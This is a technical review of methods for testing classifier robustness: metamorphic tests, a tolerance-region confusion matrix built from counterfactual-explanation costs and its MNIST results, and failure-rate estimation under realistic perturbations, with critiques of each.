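Domain knowledge can justify an edit when an expert knows that the edited detail has no bearing on the answer. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose that a prediction of death in intensive care should stay the same when only the recorded unit type changes. The position of evidence in the input may be another such detail. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) moved the critical evidence to the far end of a sequence of medical images.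 Some diagnoses changed, and in one case 67% of the changes were to "unsure".

How to test also depends on why an edit is justified. A spammer will look for a misspelling that gets past the classifier, so the tester should search for one too. Changes caused by instruments or weather are not chosen to make the classifier fail, so a failure rate is more informative than a search for the worst case. If the classifier must follow a rule without exceptions, one violation is enough to show a fault.

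### What one can do with an interpretable failure

A noise pattern that fools a classifier proves that an error exists. An engineer can save the pattern and reproduce the error exactly, and such patterns often fool other networks too. But the pattern is a list of thousands of numbers, and it is hard to say what else it implies. If a classifier fails when a photograph is rotated by five degrees, another team can check for the same failure using its own camera and photographs.

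People who know the domain can also dispute a failure of this kind. Wu and colleagues tested models of heart disease on 61 patients and found that increasing ST depression, a warning sign on the electrocardiogram, often lowered the predicted risk. All three models broke the expected relation in 77% to 87% of cases. A cardiologist can judge whether that expectation is sound for these patients. The cause was also visible in the simplest model, a logistic regression, which had learned a negative weight for ST depression, so an engineer would know where to start fixing it.

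If varying one feature within its measurement resolution changes a prediction, Kuriabov and colleagues suggest measuring that feature more precisely, so the repair may not involve the classifier.

An intelligible test can still be given too much credit. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure value and retrained their models. The usual accuracy measure moved by at most 0.007, while they report a large shift in their own test. But the test's plausibility filter rejected all 61 records because blood pressure can't be negative, not because the test found a broken relation. An ordinary range check would have rejected them too.

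### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers had a similar idea well before the debate about neural networks. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, but often there is none. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking how outputs relate to each other instead. For example, a program that solves simultaneous equations should return the same solution after the tester swaps two of the equations.

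*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) explains the method with the standard example, the sine function. Few people know whether −0.5365 is the right value for $\sin(12)$, but everyone can look up the identity $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$. The tester can use this identity in place of a known correct output by running the program on 12 and on $\pi - 12$ and comparing the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug.

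For a classifier $f$ and an edit $g$ with settings $t$, the simplest relation is

$$f(g(x, t)) = f(x).$$

If an edit to $x$ preserves its correct label but changes the classifier's prediction, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. This check needs no labels, so a tester can use the unlabelled inputs that a system receives in service. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to image search, where the results for an edited picture should belong to the same category as the original picture. The check misses errors that are the same before and after the edit, such as a cat classified as a dog both times. *TestifAI* (2026) avoids this by using labelled inputs and counting those that the classifier still gets right after the edit.

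A test relation can limit how a prediction changes after an edit without requiring it to stay the same. Wu and colleagues, for example, require that predicted mortality not fall by more than 0.01 when a patient's age rises by ten years and nothing else changes. A norm-ball test has no equivalent, because its only criterion is that the answer stays the same.

A test of the sine function can check a relation that is a theorem, such as sin(π − x) = sin(x). *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) distinguishes relations that a classifier must satisfy from those that a user merely expects. When a classifier breaks an expected relation, its output differs from what the user expected, but the user may be wrong.

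### Objections to choosing the edits

Edit tests are criticized as subjective because the rule behind an edit may be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested the rule that changing a patient's recorded sex should not affect the predicted risk of heart disease. Their models broke it in 28% to 87% of cases, but sex is an established risk factor, so many of these violations may be medically sound. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the rules. Even a sensible rule can be applied badly. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that manual checks of 967 reported violations confirmed only 62% as real faults, and that faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. Using a norm ball also involves a choice, but nobody has to judge each perturbation once that choice is made.

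A list of edits is also never complete. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points to attacks with patterned eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, which are hard to specify mathematically, and argues that any single, simply defined type of perturbation is probably insufficient. That objection applies to the norm ball too, but the ball has the advantage of containing every small change, including those nobody has thought of.

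Developers can also train on the same kinds of edits that a benchmark tests. If it includes rotations, they can add rotated pictures to the training set and raise the score without making the classifier any better at handling fog. Adversarial training can likewise raise the score on norm-bounded noise without improving robustness to other changes. To show broader robustness, the gain must extend to changes that the developers did not train on.

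Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest excluding whole families of content-preserving edits from training and using them for testing. They thought this more reliable than searching for the worst case, because later attacks had broken at least 18 published defences that had passed their own evaluations. AutoAttack has since made worst-case scores within a norm ball more dependable, which weakens this argument. They also did not expect a classifier that passes the held-out tests to withstand an intelligent attacker, who can use a family of edits that the tests did not include.

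## The tolerance-region confusion matrix, a test built from explanations

Kuriabov and colleagues test classifiers by assigning a penalty to every possible change, rather than working from a list of edits. The penalty should be low for changes that a person can understand. They then search for the classes that can be reached within a penalty limit and record the results in a table, the tolerance-region confusion matrix.

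The cost comes from their work on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation explains a prediction by identifying a small change to the input that would have produced a different one, such as the rise in income that would turn a loan rejection into an approval. Such a change need not reveal an error, since an applicant with a higher income may deserve a different answer. But the computation is the same as an attacker's search for the lowest-cost change that produces a chosen class.

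### The three-part loss

Suppose the search starts from an input $x^{o}$ and has to reach class $y^*$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x, y^*) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{XA-}L_0}(x, x^{o}) + \lambda_2\,\|x - x^{o}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each kind of cost matters. The first term measures how far the target class is behind the leading class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{j \ne y^*} p_j(x) - p_{y^*}(x)\Big).$$

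If the classifier gives the leader a probability of 0.7 and the target 0.2, the term is 0.5. It drops to zero once the target's probability reaches the leader's. An optional margin makes the search end slightly past the boundary. The last term is the squared L2 norm, which discourages large changes.

The middle term is the new one. Kuriabov and colleagues call it the explainability-aware L0 penalty, or XA-L0. An ordinary L0 penalty counts changed features, but it has no useful gradient, and it treats two related features like any other two. XA-L0 looks at pairs instead:

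$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XA-}L_0} = \sum_{(i,j)} W_{ij}\,\sigma(|x_i - x_i^{o}|)\,\sigma(|x_j - x_j^{o}|), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10u}} - 1 .$$

The function $\sigma$ is a soft switch that equals 0 for an unchanged feature, 0.46 for a change of 0.1 and 0.99 for a change of 0.5. A pair therefore adds to the penalty only if both of its features change, and the weight $W_{ij}$ scales the penalty for changing them together.

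For tables, one choice of weight uses the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between two features:

$$W_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|\rho_{ij}|}{\max |\rho|} .$$

The most correlated pair in the table gets a weight of 0, and an uncorrelated pair gets 1. Another version sorts the $d$ features by correlation into about $\sqrt{d}$ groups and penalizes changes within a group less than changes across groups.

For images, the weight depends on the distance $r$ between two pixels, $W = 1 - e^{-r^2/8}$. Neighbouring pixels get 0.12 and pixels five apart get 0.96, so a compact patch is penalized less than the same number of scattered pixels. Another version, for photographs, ignores pairs and adds up a separate penalty for each changed pixel, which is lowest on or near detected edges.

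The search keeps the classifier fixed and uses its gradient to adjust the input. Afterwards, a thresholding step undoes any very small change to a feature. For tabular data, the threshold is 0.05 standard deviations. For images, the program tries thresholds from one to ten brightness steps and keeps the largest that still gives the target class.

### Two edits with the same norm

In a table with standardized features, each feature has a standard deviation of 1. If two features each change by 0.5, the squared L2 norm of the change is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$.

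If these two are the most correlated pair in the table, with a correlation of 0.9, their weight and pair penalty are both 0, and the total cost is 0.50. If their correlation is only 0.1, the weight is $1 - 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.89$, the penalty is $0.89 \times 0.987^2 \approx 0.87$, and the total cost is about 1.37. Both edits have an L2 norm of 0.71, so no L2 ball can separate them, but a tolerance of 1 admits the first and excludes the second.

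The formula uses only the sizes of the changes and of the correlation, so it ignores direction. Suppose the two correlated features are upper and lower blood pressure readings. Raising both by 0.5 gives a score of 0.50. Lowering the upper one and raising the lower one by the same amount also gives 0.50, even though this is the change that can produce an impossible record. Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure that accounts for direction, separates the two cases. Its square is about 0.26 when the readings move together and 5.0 when they move in opposite directions. XA-L0 also adds nothing when only one feature changes, however closely that feature is tied to the rest. Both gaps matter because the method is meant to avoid nonsensical edits.

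### Tables and an insurance customer

Kuriabov and colleagues tested the penalty on seven tabular datasets, using it to correct a small neural network's mistakes. For medium-sized edits on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, a search that penalised only the L2 norm changed 28.2 features on average. Adding a smoothed L0 penalty reduced this to 16.7, and using XA-L0 with correlation weights instead reduced it to 7.5. On an insurance dataset with 85 features, the three figures were 80.7, 31.6 and 13.8. The advantage was smaller on datasets where the correlations are weak or all similar.

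So the edits are shorter, which helps anyone who has to read them. It is less clear whether they are more coherent, because the coherence score in these experiments uses the same weights $W$ as the penalty, so a search that minimises the penalty tends to score well by construction. No people judged the edits.

The paper's example of an insurance customer shows the difficulty. The network gave this customer a 0.430 probability of buying a policy. The XA-L0 search raised it to 0.500 with three changes, while a rival method needed eight. Kuriabov and colleagues describe the largest change as a change in relationship status. But the variable is MRELOV, and according to UCI KDD Archive's *The Insurance Company Benchmark (COIL 2000)* (2000), every variable whose name starts with M describes the customer's postcode area. Sentient Machine Research's *The Insurance Company (TIC) Benchmark* (2000)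 lists it as "Other relation", recorded in ten percentage bands. The edit therefore alters the mix of households in the neighbourhood. The customer could change that only by moving house, which would probably change many of the 42 other area variables too.

The other two changes are to the number of fire policies and the contribution to trailer policies. The three features all come from different groups in the method's grouping, so in this case the penalty kept the edit short but did not keep it within related features. The edit may still accurately describe what the network responds to, but nobody could follow it as advice.

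### From costs to a matrix

To turn the cost into a robustness test, Kuriabov and colleagues fix a limit $\tau$ and define the tolerance region of an input as everything that costs no more than that:

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau(x^{o}) = \{\,x' : \mathcal{L}_{\text{XA-}L_0}(x', x^{o}) + \|x' - x^{o}\|_2^2 \le \tau\,\}.$$

The tolerance region is a perturbation set with budget $\tau$. A class $j$ is reachable from $x^{o}$ if the classifier predicts $j$ somewhere in the region. The entry $C_{ij}$ of the matrix is the number of inputs of true class $i$ from which class $j$ is reachable. Dividing each row by the number of inputs in that class turns the counts into shares.

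An ordinary confusion matrix records one prediction for each input, so each row adds up to 1, but in the tolerance-region matrix an input can appear in several columns. In the paper's toy example, with four classes of points on a plane and L2 distance as the cost, the ordinary matrix shows no errors. At a tolerance of 0.30, however, about 74% of the points in class 0 can reach class 1, about 14% can reach class 2, and none can reach class 3.

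A developer can see from the off-diagonal entries which confusions a small change can cause, which a single robust accuracy figure doesn't show. Kuriabov and colleagues read an entry as an estimate of the probability that an input "can be perturbed into class j". This is the share of inputs for which such a change exists, not the chance that a change will cause an error. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) illustrates the difference with two points that are equally likely to be misclassified under natural variation, although one is much further from its nearest counterfactual because the boundary between the classes is curved.

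Two scores summarise the matrix for $N$ inputs and $K$ classes:

$$\gamma_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_{ii}, \qquad \gamma_v = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij} .$$

Kuriabov and colleagues present $\gamma_a$ as robust accuracy and $\gamma_v$ as vulnerability.

The first label is wrong. $C_{ii}$ counts every input from which the right class is reachable. That includes images the classifier gets right, even if every wrong class is also reachable, and images it gets wrong, if some edit corrects the answer. Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, whereas $\gamma_a$ can only rise, unless the search misses an edit that exists. At the larger tolerances, $\gamma_a$ was close to 1 for all the classifiers, including one for which every wrong class was reachable from every image.

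The vulnerability score is more useful, but with ten classes its maximum is 0.9 rather than 1, because the formula divides by $K$ although each input has only $K - 1$ wrong classes. Multiplying the ten-class score by ten gives the average number of wrong classes reachable from an image.

### The MNIST experiment

Kuriabov and colleagues computed the matrix for four classifiers of handwritten digits, using 100 MNIST test images, ten of each digit. The classifiers were a convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images; logistic regression, which compares weighted sums of the pixels; a decision tree, which tests one pixel at a time; and a random forest, which combines many such trees.

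For each image and target class, they ran the search with a range of values of a single weight $\lambda$ on the whole cost and kept the lowest-cost edit that worked. The vulnerability scores were as follows.

| Classifier | Tolerance 120 | Tolerance 350 | Tolerance 700 | Wrong classes reachable per image at 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| Decision tree | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.098 | 0.73 |
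| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.278 | 2.06 |
| Neural network | 0.280 | 0.737 | 0.900 | 7.37 |

(The paper gives the smallest tolerance as 120 in most places and as 110 in one.)

The network was the most accurate of the four on unedited images and by far the most vulnerable. At a tolerance of 700 it reached the maximum score, because the search could edit any of the 100 images to make the network classify it as any digit. At 350 the search succeeded for 737 of the 900 combinations of an image and a wrong class, compared with 16 for the forest.

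These counts also bound the true robust accuracy. Each image has nine wrong classes, so the network's 737 successes must come from at least 82 images, and its robust accuracy at 350 was at most 18%. The forest's 16 successes come from between 2 and 16 images, which would put its robust accuracy between 84% and 98% if the search found every possible success. Some of the 16 may have needed no edit because the forest already misclassified the image.

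A difference of 737 to 16 is too large to be explained by the small sample, though with ten images per digit, a single image changes an entry of the matrix by ten percentage points. The interpretation of this difference depends on which edits the tolerance allows and how well the search worked for each classifier.

### What a tolerance of 350 allows

The numbers 120, 350 and 700 have no obvious meaning, but the formula gives some idea of their size. The following figures count each pair of pixels once and measure brightness from 0 to 1.

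The penalty is meant to favor compact changes over scattered ones. Turning a 4-by-4 block from black to white gives a penalty of about 67, while changing sixteen pixels that are far apart gives about 136, so a tolerance of 120 allows the block but not the scattered pixels. Random-looking noise that changes all 784 pixels by eight brightness steps has a penalty of about 7,200, far outside every tolerance in the experiment.

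But the region also includes many changes that nobody would call interpretable. Changing every pixel by one brightness step gives a penalty of about 115, which is within the smallest tolerance. And because each pair adds at most 1 to the penalty, a tolerance of 120 allows any change to 15 pixels, however scattered, while 350 allows any change to 25 pixels and 700 any change to 36. The penalty makes the search prefer compact edits but does not limit the region to them.

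Edits of this size can also change the correct label. Closing the two gaps on the left of a 3 makes it an 8. If that takes 25 pixels or fewer, the edit is within a tolerance of 350, and the matrix counts a classifier that correctly labels the image "8" as vulnerable. The hand-redrawn MNIST digits of Sharif and colleagues differed from the originals in about 35 pixels on average, and people rarely read them as the original digit. Many such redrawings would fit within a tolerance of 700.

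A very low score at that tolerance is therefore also suspect. Suppose half of the 100 images can be redrawn, by changing 36 pixels or fewer, so that people read them as another digit. A classifier that agreed with people would then have about 50 reachable wrong classes, one for each redrawn image, and a score of about 0.05. The forest scored 0.027. Either the search missed some edits, or the forest is excessively invariant, meaning its prediction stays the same when the digit has changed.

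### Unequal searches

Kuriabov and colleagues searched the neural network by following its own gradient. For each of the other three classifiers, they followed the gradient of a surrogate, a small neural network trained to imitate the classifier's class probabilities. They counted an edit only if it also worked on the original classifier, so the successes are genuine. A failure, however, may mean only that the surrogate was a poor guide, and they don't report how closely the surrogates matched the originals. Errors of this kind make the three older classifiers, but not the network, look more robust than they are.

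Logistic regression didn't need a surrogate, because it has its own gradient. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, showed how to solve a closely related search problem exactly. They minimise the squared L2 distance plus a term that falls as the target class becomes more probable. This sum has a single minimum, which their method finds in about a second or less, even with many classes and very many features. The pair terms in XA-L0 mean that a single minimum is no longer guaranteed, but the method could be used to check the surrogate for logistic regression under plain L2.

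The forest's score is the most doubtful. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, report that for a forest trained on MNIST, the smallest change that alters the answer has an average L2 norm of 0.018. However it is spread over the pixels, a change that small comes to at most about 3 in the tolerance formula, and the smallest tolerance is 120. Their forest was a different one, with an accuracy of 91%, but if the forest in the experiment resembled it, most images could be misclassified after a change well within tolerance, and the search found almost none of these changes.

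The kind of edit may explain why. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that attacks designed on other models easily fooled forests trained to distinguish 8s from 9s. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack shifts nearly every pixel slightly, so it crosses such a threshold in most of the trees. Forests held up much better on a malware dataset, where the attack could alter only a few features, because a few features rarely affect all the trees. XA-L0 steers the search towards a few neighbouring pixels. The forest may really resist such edits, in which case the score describes the edits that the search tends to produce and not the tolerance region that defines the score.

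The first term of the search's loss uses probabilities, so its gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. Croce and Hein found the same weakness in attacks based on cross-entropy. The search would then miss failures of a confident neural network, but also of a surrogate that imitates a decision tree, since a fully grown tree always gives its predicted class a probability of 1. This could therefore push the results either way.

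The other concerns how costs are recorded. If the search reaches a class at every value of $\lambda$, Kuriabov and colleagues record its cost as lower than every tolerance, whatever the edit's actual cost. This suits the class that the classifier already predicts, which needs no edit. For other classes, it is harmless only if the largest $\lambda$ is big enough. The first term of the loss starts at 1 or less, so a search that ends with a loss no higher than it began with has $\lambda \times \text{cost} \le 1$. If the largest $\lambda$ is at least $1/120 \approx 0.0083$, success at every value implies a cost below 120. If it is smaller, the matrix could record high-cost edits as low-cost, especially for the classifier that is easiest to search. The paper doesn't give the values it used.

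An older experiment that used one search for every model came out the other way round. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, scored classifiers by the average distance to the nearest counterfactual, relative to the typical distance between two inputs of the same class. They found the counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random inputs in another class, keeps the closest ones, and mutates and recombines them. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so nobody has to build a surrogate. On three small tables the neural network came out as the most robust and the decision tree as the least:

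| Table | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.387 | 0.486 |
| Breast cancer | 0.081 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Iris flowers | 0.132 | 0.235 | 0.241 |

(A support vector machine is another older type of classifier.) This result means that the MNIST ranking doesn't establish a general rule that trees are more robust than networks. It doesn't refute the ranking itself, because the data here are small tables rather than images, and a genetic algorithm can also miss the nearest counterfactual.

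### What a fair comparison would need

Kuriabov and colleagues say that their matrix reveals aspects of robustness that "remain invisible under conventional adversarial or norm-bounded evaluations". But they compared it only with ordinary confusion matrices, which involve no perturbation, and any adversarial search would reveal differences that an ordinary confusion matrix does not show. They did not run a norm-bounded attack on the same four classifiers, so it is unknown whether projected gradient descent would have ranked them in the same order. It could well also find failures nearly everywhere for an ordinarily trained network.

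Sharma and colleagues compared their score for three ImageNet networks with CLEVER, an existing robustness score that uses the network's gradients. The networks ranked in the same order on both scores, although the confidence intervals for the lower two overlapped.

The most informative experiment would vary the cost function and the search separately. The definition of the tolerance region allows any cost function, so a tester could build the matrix twice for the same classifiers and images, once with XA-L0 and once with plain L2. If the ranking changed, the structure of the edits would be responsible. The tester should also search the neural network through a surrogate, as for the other three classifiers. If the network's score of 0.737 then dropped towards the forest's, the surrogates would account for much of the gap. Using the strongest known search for each classifier, including one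 made for trees, would be better still.

The comparison should also include attacks that favour structured changes, which existed before XA-L0. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) penalises changes by groups of pixels and tests this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does something similar with overlapping groups, reports success on every image attacked, and offers its perturbations as counterfactual explanations. The distinction Kuriabov and colleagues draw between noise-like attacks and coherent explanations is therefore less clear than they suggest, and their experiments include neither method.

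Finally, people should look at the edited digits. If they still read an edited 3 as a 3, a classifier that answers "8" is wrong. If they read it as an 8, the tester should exclude it from the vulnerability score and perhaps count it against any classifier that still answers "3".

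## The case for measuring how often realistic inputs fail

The tolerance-region matrix can show that an edit reaches a wrong class, but not whether anyone will ever submit that edit. A successful attack inside a norm ball has the same limitation. Some researchers think that a failing change matters for safety only in proportion to how likely it is, whether it looks like noise or a sensible edit, and that testers should therefore estimate a failure rate.

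### An acceptable risk instead of zero risk

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) first stated this view formally in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to be perfectly robust, so a good enough search will find a failure in every candidate. Knowing that a failure exists therefore doesn't help the manufacturer decide whether the car is safe to put on the road. Webb and colleagues propose comparing the probability of failure with the level of risk that is acceptable for the application.

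The tester supplies a distribution $p$ over inputs and a function $s$ that is zero or more when the network fails. For a classifier, $s$ can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. The failure rate $P$ is the probability that an input drawn from $p$ gives an $s$ of zero or more, and researchers call $1 - P$ the network's probabilistic robustness.

Zhao associates worst-case tests with security and failure rates with safety, and stresses that safety is a property of a whole system. Engineers express the reliability of flight control software in failures per unit of time, and that of a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown in failures per demand. A classifier's failure rate can be used to calculate a system's failure rate. If the classifier fails on one demand in 1,000 and an independent backup fails on one in 100, both fail on one demand in 100,000. Robust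 accuracy can't be used in this calculation. But the classifier's failure rate has to be measured on a distribution of inputs that matches the inputs the system will receive in service, and Zhao considers how to derive a system's reliability rigorously from its classifier's an open problem.

### Why distance to the nearest failure can mislead

Scher and Trügler's 2022 paper on naturally occurring perturbations applies the idea to single predictions. In its example, an insurer's model rejects a customer. If the customer challenges the decision, the insurer wants to show that slightly different inputs would not have changed it. The relevant quantity is the probability that errors that the customer's data may contain would change the prediction. Each input gets its own error distribution because, for example, a temperature sensor may be noisier at some temperatures than at others.

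Distance to the nearest counterfactual is a poor substitute for this probability. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" only if two features both exceed their thresholds, and both features have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. An input that is 1 above the first threshold and far above the second changes class with a probability of 16%. An input that is 1 above both thresholds is equally far from its nearest counterfactual, but changes class with a probability of $1 - 0.841^2 \approx 29\%$.

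The direction of the errors matters too, even when the boundary is flat. For an input at a distance of 1 from the boundary, errors change the prediction 2% of the time if their standard deviation towards the boundary is 0.5, and 31% of the time if it is 2.

Scher and Trügler estimate the probability that a perturbation changes a prediction by drawing many perturbed copies of an input, running the classifier on each and counting the changed predictions. Their most realistic case is a small neural network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will be below 10 km. It uses ten weather variables from a dataset with ten alternative reconstructions of each hour's weather. The spread among the reconstructions indicates how uncertain each variable is and how the errors vary together. For many hours, almost none of the draws changed the prediction, and no hour had changes in more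 than half of its draws.

Even here the error distribution is rough. A covariance matrix computed in the usual way from ten reconstructions has zero variance in at least one direction of a ten-variable space, so the test included no errors in that direction. The method also measures only whether a forecast is stable, not whether it is right.

### Blurred images of bowel tissue

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured failure rates for networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. They applied six kinds of corruption, including defocus, motion blur and changes in staining. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly, but 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images and under defocus, but scored only 40.74% under motion blur. A norm-bounded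 attack would probably have reduced both networks' accuracy to near zero without revealing that blur is a particular weakness.

The score of 40.20% applies only to blurred images, so it is not a hospital's overall failure rate. Zhang and colleagues adapted their corruptions from general computer vision and did not estimate how often each one occurs in a laboratory. Suppose that 2% of a laboratory's images are blurred and that the network gets 60% of those wrong. Blur then causes errors on 1.2% of all images, far below the network's error rate of about 9% on clean images. If a badly maintained microscope blurs 30% of the images, blur causes errors on 18% of all images and becomes the main source of error.

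### What a clean sample allows

A tester who draws $n$ independent trials and sees no failure has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, a clean run has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$.

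| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A run of 300 trials without a failure supports at most the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises that limit to about 1.6%. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a classifier that fails a quarter of the time.

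The trials have to be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. Three hundred random rotations of one photograph support a claim about that photograph. Thirty rotations of each of ten photographs are not 300 independent trials for a claim about photographs in general. If failure depends almost entirely on the photograph, they are equivalent to about ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%.

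With 10,000 independent draws, an estimated failure rate has a 95% margin of error of at most about one percentage point, whether the input has ten features or 150,000. Scher and Trügler expect plain sampling to stop working when inputs have many features, which seems too pessimistic about the sampling itself. Describing a realistic distribution does get harder with more features.

### Rare failures

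Measuring a very small failure rate takes far more draws than bounding it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability near $10^{-r}$ with a 10% error takes about $10^{r+2}$ plain draws. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million draws, so a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would need about 28 hours to test a single image with synthetic noise. The test is impractical if every draw needs a new photograph and a person to label it.

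Webb and colleagues reduce the cost with adaptive multi-level splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones:

1. Draw a set of inputs from $p$ and compute $s$, which measures how close each one is to failing.
2. Keep the inputs closest to failure, say the top 10%, and use the lowest value of $s$ among them as the new threshold.
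3. Copy the survivors until the set is back to its original size. Move each copy by many small random steps that respect $p$ and never fall below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares together.

Six rounds that each keep 10% of the copies give an estimate of $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With 5,400 inputs and 100 moves per copy, this takes about 2.7 million evaluations. The error would again be about 10% if the moves make the copies nearly independent. The method requires the network's scores as well as its predicted labels. If no failure exists, the threshold never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. This zero is a statistical estimate and does not prove that no failure exists.

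### Sampling around an attack

If 700,000 random perturbations of an image produce no error, the 95% limit on its failure rate is about four in a million, yet an attack may succeed on the same image. Rossolini studies the ground between these extremes by drawing noise that leans towards a successful attack:

1. Attack the image, take the perturbation $\delta$ and divide it by its L2 length to get a direction $v$.
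2. Draw Gaussian noise $z$ with a standard deviation of 1 for every input value, and add $\kappa v$. The concentration $\kappa$ controls how strongly the noise leans towards the attack.
3. Rescale the sum to the same norm as $\delta$ and add it to the image.
4. Repeat 256 times and record the share of wrong predictions.

This share estimates the directional perturbation risk,

$$\mathcal{R}(x; v, \kappa, r) = \Pr_{z}\left[f\big(x + \Pi_r(\kappa v + z)\big) \ne y\right],$$

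where $\Pi_r$ is the rescaling to norm $r$. At $\kappa = 0$ the noise has no preferred direction, and as $\kappa$ grows the samples close in on the attack. A high risk at low $\kappa$ means that the attack has found a broad region of failure.

With $D$ input values, $z$ has a length of about $\sqrt{D}$, so the noise leans only slightly toward the attack when $\kappa$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{D}$. Rossolini uses $\kappa^* = D^{1/4}$ as a reference value, which is about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. At this value on ImageNet, the angle between the noise and the attack is still about 87 degrees.

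Rossolini's own attack, called DN for "directional noisy", averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image at each step, which favours broad regions. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the results included these:

| Network | Attack | Images fooled | Average risk at $\kappa^*$ | $\kappa$ needed for a risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DN | 99.0% | 0.106 | 41 |
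| ResNet-50 | Fast gradient sign | 92.9% | 0.094 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.015 | 244 |
| ViT-B | DN | 78.2% | 0.045 | 83 |
| ViT-B | PGD, 20 steps | 99.7% | 0.009 | 379 |

PGD fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but noise leaning towards PGD's perturbations caused errors only 1.5% of the time. The one-step fast gradient sign method, which researchers usually regard as weak, found much broader regions of error. At low concentrations, the images at high risk were mostly those that the network already classified with low confidence. For ViT-B, a newer type of network called a transformer, no image classified with a confidence above 0.8 had a risk of 0.5 or more at $\kappa = 20$.

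Rossolini describes noise at the reference value as statistically plausible, which seems too generous. In undirected noise, the component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1. At $\kappa^*$ on ImageNet, the component along the attack direction averages about 19. The probability that undirected noise would have a component that large in that direction is below $10^{-80}$. The 0.106 therefore measures how broad the failures are, and probably overstates the failures that sensor noise of the same size would cause. Rossolini does not claim that the reference value is universal, and supports it by showing that the ranking of images by risk stays fairly similar up to about that point.

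The L-infinity comparison also uses noise that is much fainter overall than the attack. Rossolini's appendix describes the rescaling as division by the norm, which for L-infinity is the largest single change. Among 150,000 Gaussian values, the largest is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero. At a budget of 4/255, a typical value therefore moves by less than one brightness step, while the fast gradient sign method moves nearly every value by four. The L2 experiments avoid this problem and still show a large gap. With a budget of 1.0, DN fooled ResNet-50 on 95.7% of images, while the average risk at the reference value was 0.128.

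### The distribution is an assumption

A failure rate depends on the distribution the tester chose, and the ranking of classifiers can too. Wang and colleagues tested four ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, using uniform noise and a noise distribution they had trained to cause errors. They scored each network only on images it classified correctly without noise.

| Network | Right under uniform noise | Right under learned noise | Right under AutoAttack |
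|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.25% | 81.32% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | 93.36% | 74.53% | 0.00% |

ResNet-18 ranks first under uniform noise and third under learned noise. The learned distribution is meant to be the worst in its permitted family, but the search does not reliably find it. ResNet-18 scored 76.27% when the noise could depend on both the image and its correct class, and 64.88% when it could depend on the class alone, although the added freedom should only make the noise more harmful. The learned distribution may also be unrealistic, since a camera's noise does not normally depend on the correct label of the object being photographed.

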